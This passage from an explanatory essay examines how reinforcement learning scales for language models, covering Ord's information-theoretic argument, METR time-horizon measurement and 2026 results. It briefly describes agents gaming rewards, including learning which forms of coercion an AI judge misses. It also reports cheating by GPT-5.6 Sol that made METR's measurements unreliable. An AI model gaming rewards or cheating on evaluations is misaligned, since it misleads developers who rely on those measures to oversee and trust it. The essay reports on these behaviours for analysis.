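Silver and Sutton also find it reassuring that experience in the physical world takes time. A drug trial can't finish overnight, however capable the agent that designed the drug. Patel sees this same delay as an obstacle to training. It might slow an agent's progress in medicine, but it wouldn't affect one that learns mostly from software.

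Byrnes's objection is a convincing criticism of the proposal, which specifies no reward that would withstand a determined attempt to game it. His prediction of an agent with no concern for people is less certain for language models. He says that today's models inherit much of their behaviour from human text, so their apparent kindness is some evidence of how they will act. His prediction is about agents that learn mainly by reinforcement, and he thinks the behaviour inherited from human text gives less protection as reinforcement learning supplies more of a model's ability.

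Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) adds that reward functions are written in code, which can't express everything people mean by an instruction. Rubrics and AI judges weaken this point, because a developer can now state in ordinary words that a fitness assistant must not coerce anyone. But the judge still has to recognise coercion, including forms the developer never imagined, while the agent is learning which forms the judge misses.

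## The compute cost of learning from outcomes

Even a reward that no agent can game carries little information. An agent may write a million tokens during a task and then learn only whether it passed, while in pretraining every token comes with a right answer. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued in 2025 that this makes reinforcement learning extremely inefficient. He also argued from OpenAI's charts that it would soon become too expensive to scale up much further.

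### How much a pass or a fail can teach

Information theory measures in bits how much a result reveals. A fair coin toss reveals one bit, and a result that was nearly certain reveals almost nothing. If an agent passes a task with probability p, each episode gives on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, however long the episode is.

| Success rate | Bits per episode |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
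| 20% | 0.72 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 |

The formula gives the same value if the success and failure rates are swapped, so an agent that succeeds 99% of the time also gets only 0.08 bits per episode. This is a problem for a developer who wants to make a good agent extremely reliable. The formula also supports choosing questions that a model gets right 20–80% of the time, since each attempt in that range gives at least 0.72 bits.

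In pretraining, a token to which the model assigned probability p provides −log₂ p bits of information. Ord estimates the amounts in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. An untrained model gets about 16 bits from each token, because there are 50,000 to 100,000 possible tokens. Once it has learned how common each token is, it gets about 11 bits, and for most of pretraining it gets perhaps 3, because much of the text has become predictable.

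For the first reasoning models, Ord assumes episodes of at least 10,000 tokens, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, he guesses a million tokens. If the accounts job also took a million tokens and the agent completed it 5% of the time, an episode would give 0.29 bits, while pretraining on the same amount of text would give about 3 million.

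These are upper limits, and Ord acknowledges that a model may learn less in either kind of training. Rewarding individual steps can raise the one-bit limit, though he doubts a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a partial score. He also accepts that whether a task succeeded is nearly always relevant to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment hardly matters.

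Ord's best guess is that the shortage of information limits the range of tasks a model can learn more than how well it learns each one. DeepMind's early Atari programs became superhuman at single games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. He therefore expects reinforcement learning to make language models much better at the tasks developers choose, but to produce fewer unplanned abilities than pretraining did.

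### Why a few bits can go a long way

R1-Zero shows that a model can improve a lot from very little information. Its accuracy on AIME rose about fivefold, although its 5.3 million answers supplied at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, which is less than a megabyte.

The blog essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) attributes such gains to the relevance of the information in the reward. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting every word, and most of those words have nothing to do with whether a given task succeeds, so the few useful bits of information get lost among the rest. A reward for success supplies far fewer bits, but all of them concern the task.

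The essay's main evidence is that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, with a target for every token, works less well than reinforcement learning. This comparison is weaker than it looks because a model's own text provides little new information beyond the fact that the attempt succeeded, so the extra targets add little.

The essay's explanation still fits the fact that reinforcement learning needs a capable starting model. A few bits of relevant information can adjust a model that nearly has a skill, but they can't teach it language from nothing. Developers therefore add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns from text resembling the behaviour they want. It then succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to work.

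*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) partly supports Ord's guess about breadth. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Some of the skill carried over. For example, Qwen's success rate on a reasoning task called BoxNet rose from 3.8% to 9.9%.

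### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares two ways of using more compute. A developer can do more reinforcement learning before release, or let the finished model think for longer about each question, which uses more *inference compute*. When OpenAI launched o1, it published two charts, one showing how AIME accuracy changed with each kind of compute. Both charts show compute on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase takes up the same distance, and cover an increase of about 100 times.

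| What OpenAI increased 100-fold | AIME accuracy | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Inference compute | About 20% to 80% | 30 points |
| Reinforcement learning compute | About 33% to 66% | 16.5 points |

The training line is about half as steep as the inference line, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Raising accuracy from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference compute but about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. The second figure is approximate, since the rounded accuracies in the table would give about 4,300. A later OpenAI chart, which also covers o1's successor o3, agrees fairly well. It shows accuracy on another version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

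This was a good deal for OpenAI while reinforcement learning made up a tiny part of the total cost, but each tenfold increase adds more to the bill:

| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pretraining compute | After a tenfold increase | Growth in total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 times |

A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had already reached 100% in July 2025. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind.

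He also estimated how much compute it would take to match a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which used about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Earlier research suggested that inference compute would have to grow about 1,000-fold to have the same effect. By his estimate, reinforcement learning would need twice as many tenfold increases, six instead of three, so its compute would have to grow a millionfold. No company could afford that starting from the level Grok 4 had reached.

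In the October 2025 version of the essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord expected one more jump in reasoning ability from a further tenfold increase in RL compute. In the revised version, he allowed for "another jump or two" from increases of 10 or 100 times. After that, he expected progress from compute to depend mainly on longer thinking, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

### Does the slope follow from the missing information?

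Ord says that the shallow training line fits the shortage of information. But a constant shortage would not make the line shallower. Suppose a method's accuracy is s log C after an amount of compute C, and a second method needs k times as much compute for the same result. The second method's accuracy is then

s log(C / k) = s log C − s log k

which is the same line shifted downwards. If k is 10,000, the second method starts far behind but gains just as much from each tenfold increase. Ord has agreed that the information argument doesn't have quite the right shape to explain the slope.

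The slope falls if the inefficiency grows during training, and longer episodes could cause this. R1-Zero's answers grew longer as it trained. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times as much compute allows only 10 times as many steps. If accuracy depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, this halves the slope.

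Developers can limit this growth. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes penalising the model for long thinking during training. On AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its answers again and improved further.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions how much can be concluded from a few points on charts that originally had no compute figures. It also argues that the cost of thinking longer is less of a burden than Ord suggests, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score. Each token cost more with the newer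 model, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months.

At the fastest rate in that range, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Epoch AI cautions that small models trained to imitate larger ones may do better on benchmarks than in real work, which would exaggerate the fall in cost.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research makes a related objection in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. A model uses more tokens for a two-day job than for a one-day job, just as a person would charge more. Rising costs threaten progress only if they rise relative to the cost of human work. Redwood Research estimates that leading models cost about 3% as much as humans on tasks the models complete half the time, and finds that this share hasn't risen as the models have improved. On these figures, the costs Ord describes are rising but are still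 far below the cost of human work.

### What controlled experiments found

Outside researchers can't rerun OpenAI's training, but Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran a large study of their own, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In most experiments they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it regularly on 1,000 similar problems that they had set aside. The pass rate R followed the curve

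R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

where C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply it improves.

For example, suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, a C_mid of 2,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1. It reaches 40% after 2,000 GPU-hours, about 56% after 20,000 and just under 60% after 200,000. The first tenfold increase in compute adds about 16 points, and the second adds only about 3.

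For their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. They also compared many ways of setting up the training:

| Choice | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Formula for updating the policy | Raises the ceiling |
| More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer | Raises the ceiling, from 52% to 61% |
| More questions in each update | Raises the ceiling but slows early progress |
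| Longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Raises the ceiling but slows early progress |
| A larger model | Raises the ceiling |
| Writing new answers while the policy updates | Mostly speed |
| How to average the loss and scale the advantages | Mostly speed |

Some processors generate the answers and others update the network. Because of differences in their arithmetic, the two groups calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, which distorts the probability ratios used in the update.

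The division between ceiling and speed isn't strict. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and then reversed them one at a time. This mainly slowed training and hardly changed the ceiling, even when they reversed the choice of formula or arithmetic. Several of the choices may fix the same instability, so removing one does little harm while the others remain.

Epoch AI points out that ScaleRL improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO in the study's comparison. Better algorithms can therefore change the slope that Ord measured, although these runs used much less compute than o1 or o3. Ord himself takes OpenAI's straight lines to be the middle of an S-shaped curve, which flattens as it nears a ceiling. If so, training the same model 10,000 times longer could bring even less improvement than he calculates, while moving to a larger model could bring more.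 In Khatri's study, a larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute.

### Studies from 2026

Later work suggests that these curves are useful over short ranges but less reliable for long forecasts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted Khatri's curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale to the first 200 steps of training, then continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. The two fits were almost indistinguishable up to step 200. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Forecasts worked well for mathematics but less well for coding and planning.

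Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, asked how to divide a fixed budget. The total number of attempts is

C = B × n × M

where B is the number of problems in each update, n is the number of attempts at each problem and M is the number of updates. With 32 problems per update, 512,000 attempts pay for 1,000 updates at 16 attempts each, or about 31 updates at 512 attempts each. In experiments using about 120,000 GPU-hours, the best n rose with the budget and then stopped rising. On easy problems, more attempts mainly made the model more reliable. On hard ones, they helped it find rare successes to learn from.

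Khatri and colleagues had found that n made little difference, but they tried only 8 to 32 attempts and kept the total per update fixed. Cheng, Xie and colleagues tried up to 2,048.

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind looked for similar laws in two video games, without language models. The average game score was hard to predict, so they compared which agents scored higher on the same levels and converted the results to Elo ratings. The best rating rose by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute, and the trend held for training runs up to 100 times larger. But in Craftax the best network size did not always grow with compute, and the researchers argue that such a law need not exist for every environment.

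In Meta's report on Muse Spark, a large commercial model, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of training steps, including on tasks outside the training data. The share of training problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts also rose, so training did not narrow the range of problems it could solve in that many attempts. Meta reported the number of steps but not how much compute they used, so these results can't be used to test Ord's figure of 10,000.

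### Better environments and the existing trend

Another reason some people expected a sudden jump was that they thought companies had scaled up reinforcement learning with poor practice environments, and that good ones would lead to much faster progress. Greenblatt argued against this in the Redwood Research essay where he estimated how many environments a billion dollars would buy.

He argued that a steady trend already includes many improvements that felt like breakthroughs to the people who made them. He thought better environments had driven a substantial part of the progress since late 2024, and that further improvements would be needed just to keep the trend going. A sudden jump would require companies to have neglected environments even though they were a much better use of money than anything else, and he saw little public evidence of such neglect.

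He applied the same reasoning to botched training runs. Companies often waste compute when they move to larger clusters, but he estimated that even a fourfold gain in effective compute would equal only about half a year of progress.

Greenblatt still expected environments to matter, and his estimates of compute costs suggest that companies can afford good ones. One long attempt at a hard software task might cost $0.10 to $1, and training on one environment might use 100 to 1,000 attempts, for a total of $10 to $1,000. Spending a similar amount to build the environment could therefore be reasonable.

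The argument is a good reason not to expect any one improvement to cause a jump, but it doesn't rule out a jump. Greenblatt counted perhaps two advances in about 20 years that had clearly broken the trend, and thought reinforcement learning had probably made 2025 progress somewhat faster than the trend.

### Has the slowdown arrived?

Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of how long a task AI models can complete, found that progress had roughly doubled in speed since 2024. It attributed much of the speedup to the early growth of reinforcement learning, which was cheap, and predicted that progress would return to its slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending.

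In February 2026, in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord gave a more cautious forecast than his essay might suggest. He expected a small slowdown that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought companies could still scale up reinforcement learning tenfold before it matched pretraining, and then tenfold again.

Companies kept increasing training compute. Meta said in August that it had significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks for Muse Spark 1.2 and broadened its training environments, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*. By the end of the year, AI systems had proved theorems that had been open for decades, which is hard to reconcile with a general slowdown in 2026. These proofs don't refute Ord, who expected most of the slowing later and thought reinforcement learning would do best in subjects like mathematics,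 where answers can be checked. The leading companies haven't published enough to separate the effects of more training, better environments and longer thinking.

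## How far task length and planning have improved

AI agents complete much longer tasks than they did two years ago, but estimates of how much longer differ by a factor of ten or more. The highest estimates come from self-contained programming tasks that a computer can score, and the lowest from everyday work inside AI companies. In mathematics, AI systems have proved theorems that people had failed to prove for generations. It is harder to establish how much of this progress comes from reinforcement learning.

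### How METR computes a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. The current version has four steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.
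2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success, p, to the human time in minutes, t.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β log₂ t

where α reflects the agent's ability and β sets how quickly its chances fall each time the task length doubles. At 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β. With α at 4.8 and β at 0.6, for example, the 50% horizon is 256 minutes, or a little over four hours. The same agent has an 80% horizon of only 52 minutes, and it would complete about 24% of 16-hour tasks.

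The time horizon is not how long an agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. For example, they often write code in one go that a person would develop in stages. A longer time horizon therefore doesn't prove that an agent can plan over more actions. It is also weak evidence about memory, because the tasks are self-contained and the attempts are independent.

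A model with a two-hour horizon is much more likely to succeed at some two-hour tasks than at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. METR also treats a batch of separate jobs as many short tasks rather than one long one, so solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still counts as a one-hour task.

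### From minutes to hours

The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In early 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For models since 2023, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days with the new tasks, compared with 165 days with the old ones. For models since 2024, the estimates were 89 and 109 days. The change in tasks probably explains some of the difference, because the new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones.

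| Model | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

(METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, so its later figures for the first five models may differ slightly.)

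The ranges widen because the test was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the test has few very long tasks and that METR, where she works, has often had to guess how long they take people. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest. In May 2026 it added Claude Mythos Preview, at roughly 16 hours according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!). METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

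Cheating made METR's June result for GPT-5.6 Sol even less certain. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* reports that METR calculated three time horizons: 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if attempts with cheating are excluded, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of them a robust measurement.

METR then published a broader update on 20 November 2026, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these abilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding.

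### Tasks that need judgement

In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results are evidence on whether training on checkable tasks carries over to other work. Designing an evaluation takes programming skill, which models have practised a great deal, but also a sense of what is worth measuring, for which no automatic check exists. If skill at checkable tasks carried over fully, at least a few of the designs should have been useful. The difficulty with the philosophical arguments also matters for training, because developers who have no automatic check can use an AI judge instead, and a model that judges arguments worse than people do will pass on its errors to any model it trains.

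Some of the gains from training on checkable problems may still carry over to judgement tasks. The models may have improved a lot and still fallen short of what METR's researchers need, and those researchers have far more information than a model does about which evaluations they lack. A more direct test would give the same judgement tasks to successive versions of one model as it trained on more checkable problems.

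### Human time and difficulty

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of t, the time a task takes humans, makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible function, f(log₂ t), which can rise steeply in some places and stay flat in others. They also allowed individual tasks and families of related tasks to be harder or easier than their length suggests.

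The new, flexible curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Between those lengths, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve also predicted success better on tasks left out of the fitting, and improved most for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

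The overall trend still holds. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it into human time, and their estimates, once rescaled, almost exactly matched METR's. METR's method therefore seems to measure general ability on these tasks well, even where its time estimates are wrong.

*How to game the METR plot* objects more broadly that the steady doubling follows almost automatically from the shape of the fitted curve and from METR's choice to add mostly leading models. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that the fitting doesn't use release dates, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption. The critique also notes that developers actively try to improve at the kinds of task METR measures, which is harder to answer because progress on those tasks could then outpace progress elsewhere.

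The longest tasks in the data take about 30 hours, and nobody knows the shape of the curve beyond that. If it stays flat, horizons could jump from days to months with little gain in ability, but if it is steep, they could stall even as models keep improving.

### Real work at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents complete OpenAI researchers' tasks without help, for two groups of tasks sorted by how long the work is expected to take a person. The last two rows below are rough estimates of the corresponding time horizons, calculated by drawing a curve of the type METR uses through each month's two success rates.

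| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The calculation treats the tasks in the two groups as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and it extends the curve to much shorter tasks than either, so the 80% figures in particular are uncertain. But they are close to Naam's estimates in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, which put the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The Google figure comes from a similar chart, covering a single period, that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model.

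Naam argues that the famous charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work. By his calculation, the 80% horizons that benchmarks imply for the newest models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's figure has grown far more slowly than forecasters expected. The multiples rest partly on projections, because METR's tests can't reliably measure the newest models. Naam estimated those models' horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability. METR measured an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's.

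His point about slow growth depends on the 80% threshold. In the calculation above, the 80% horizon rises by about a quarter in seven months. The 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold over the same period, doubling about every five months, which is only slightly slower than METR's trend since 2023. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming very reliable at short ones.

One likely reason is that many failures at work have little to do with task length. If one request in five were too vague to carry out or depended on a broken tool, no agent could succeed more than 80% of the time, even on the shortest tasks. Its 80% horizon would then be close to zero however capable it was. Naam's adjustment should remove some, but possibly not all, of this effect.

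Agents' success depends on the kind of work as well as its length, so a single time horizon doesn't show how much performance varies between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

### Why the measures differ so much

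Familiarity with the project is probably the largest single reason for the difference. METR times people who have never seen the project, while OpenAI and Google estimate how long the work would take their own staff. Naam reports estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. At ten times the speed, an insider would finish a four-hour METR task in 24 minutes, which is much closer to the 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

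Scoring accounts for part of the rest. A program can check that code passes its tests, but a colleague also cares whether the code fits the larger system and whether anyone can maintain it. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it scored their work as a whole instead of with an algorithm.

The tasks also leave out much of what makes work difficult. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that, as METR itself acknowledges, the tasks rarely involve other people or agents, require careful use of a limited resource, or penalize mistakes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that in a real workplace, what needs doing may be unclear and goals can change. The small firm that wants to move its accounts would face most of these problems. An agent might convert every file correctly and still fail because nobody had told it that one customer's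 invoices are handled differently.

METR's benchmark seems to provide some evidence about how soon AI might replace human workers, though Witkin concludes that it provides almost none. Nguyen and Fithian found that, across METR's software tasks as a whole, the time a task takes humans predicts well how hard it is for AI, and OpenAI's records show substantial progress on real work over the same period. But the absolute number of hours doesn't transfer from one setting to another. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, similarly treats horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the people and tasks chosen for comparison.

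### The mathematics of 2026

The most impressive results are in mathematics. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that the proof originally ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how AI helped settle another problem earlier that year, one that had been open for 87 years.

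A proof fails if any necessary step is wrong, so these results show that AI systems can keep a very long argument correct. They might be less reliable without a checker, because Lean rejects faulty steps before errors can build up.

The length of the proof is also a poor measure of how long the reasoning had to be, since Claude removed 99.6% of the lines without losing the result. Many parts of a formal proof can be proved separately and in any order, and METR wouldn't count work that divides so easily as one long task. The plan is harder to divide, because it involves choosing which intermediate results to aim for and working out how they will fit together. A model that contributes to that plan is doing long-range planning. Since Alpoge shares the credit, the finished proof doesn't show how much of the plan was Claude's.

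The result is clearer on the limits of human data. Silver and Sutton argued that human text can't contain theorems nobody has discovered, and the model had no proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy. AI can therefore go beyond what people have written, at least where a checker can confirm the result. This supports Silver and Sutton's goal more than their explanation of how to reach it, because the proof may depend heavily on ideas that the model learned from human mathematics and combined in a new way, with the help of a very large search.

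Knowing how the model behind the proof was trained would help settle this, but public accounts don't break down what each stage of training contributed. More generally, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* in October 2025 that all major general-purpose models were by then using reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. AlphaProof shows that a model can also practise with a checker during training, but Anthropic may not have trained Claude that way.

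### How much comes from reinforcement learning

Timing is the best evidence that work done after pretraining contributed a lot. Bengio and colleagues note that the leading score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath rose from about 10% to 25% during 2025. The 50% time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August. These gains came largely without bigger training runs, which suggests that they came from this later work rather than from pretraining.

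But developers changed several things at once. Reinforcement learning taught models to write long reasoning before they answered, so the gains from training and from inference compute arrived together. They also depend on each other. Suppose a model had these success rates before and after training:

| | Short limit on reasoning | Long limit on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10% | 15% |
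| After reinforcement learning | 20% | 50% |

The total gain is 40 percentage points. Training alone adds 10 points and longer reasoning alone adds 5. The other 25 come from combining them, because the training taught the model to make good use of longer reasoning. Training can therefore be credited with 10 points if it is added first or 35 if it is added second, and both figures are valid.

Separating the causes would take experiments that change one thing at a time:

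| What to change | What to keep the same | What it would isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Pretrained model, reasoning limit, agent software | The effect of the training |
| Reasoning limit | Trained model, agent software | The effect of inference compute |
| Tools, memory and instructions | Trained model, reasoning limit | The effect of agent software |
| Pretrained model | Reinforcement learning, reasoning limit, agent software | The effect of pretraining |

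Researchers, including Yang, have made the first comparison with models whose developers released versions from both before and after reinforcement learning. Outsiders usually can't do this for the leading commercial models because the companies don't release the earlier versions.

METR came close to the third comparison when it moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to a system called Inspect. The change made little difference. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes with Vivaria and 270 with Inspect. On the new tasks, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect. So the switch in software doesn't explain the trend. However, METR did not compare agents with and without memory or teams of helpers, and those could matter much more on tasks that last for days.

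OpenAI's internal data have the same problem as the public trend, because spending on agents rose along with their success rates. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computing a day in October, 62% more than in September. Some of that growth probably came from researchers giving agents more tasks, but each task may also have used more computing.

The causes are even harder to separate because AI itself contributes to the research. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that by October 2026 the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. METR estimated that AI assistance with research accounted for about 80% of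 the speed-up, but warned that its index covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real gain. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the speed-up.

Even if METR's estimate is right, it doesn't show what the AI assistance improved. Claude could have helped Anthropic's researchers build better practice environments, which would show up as gains from reinforcement learning, or improve pretraining methods or agent software. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it.
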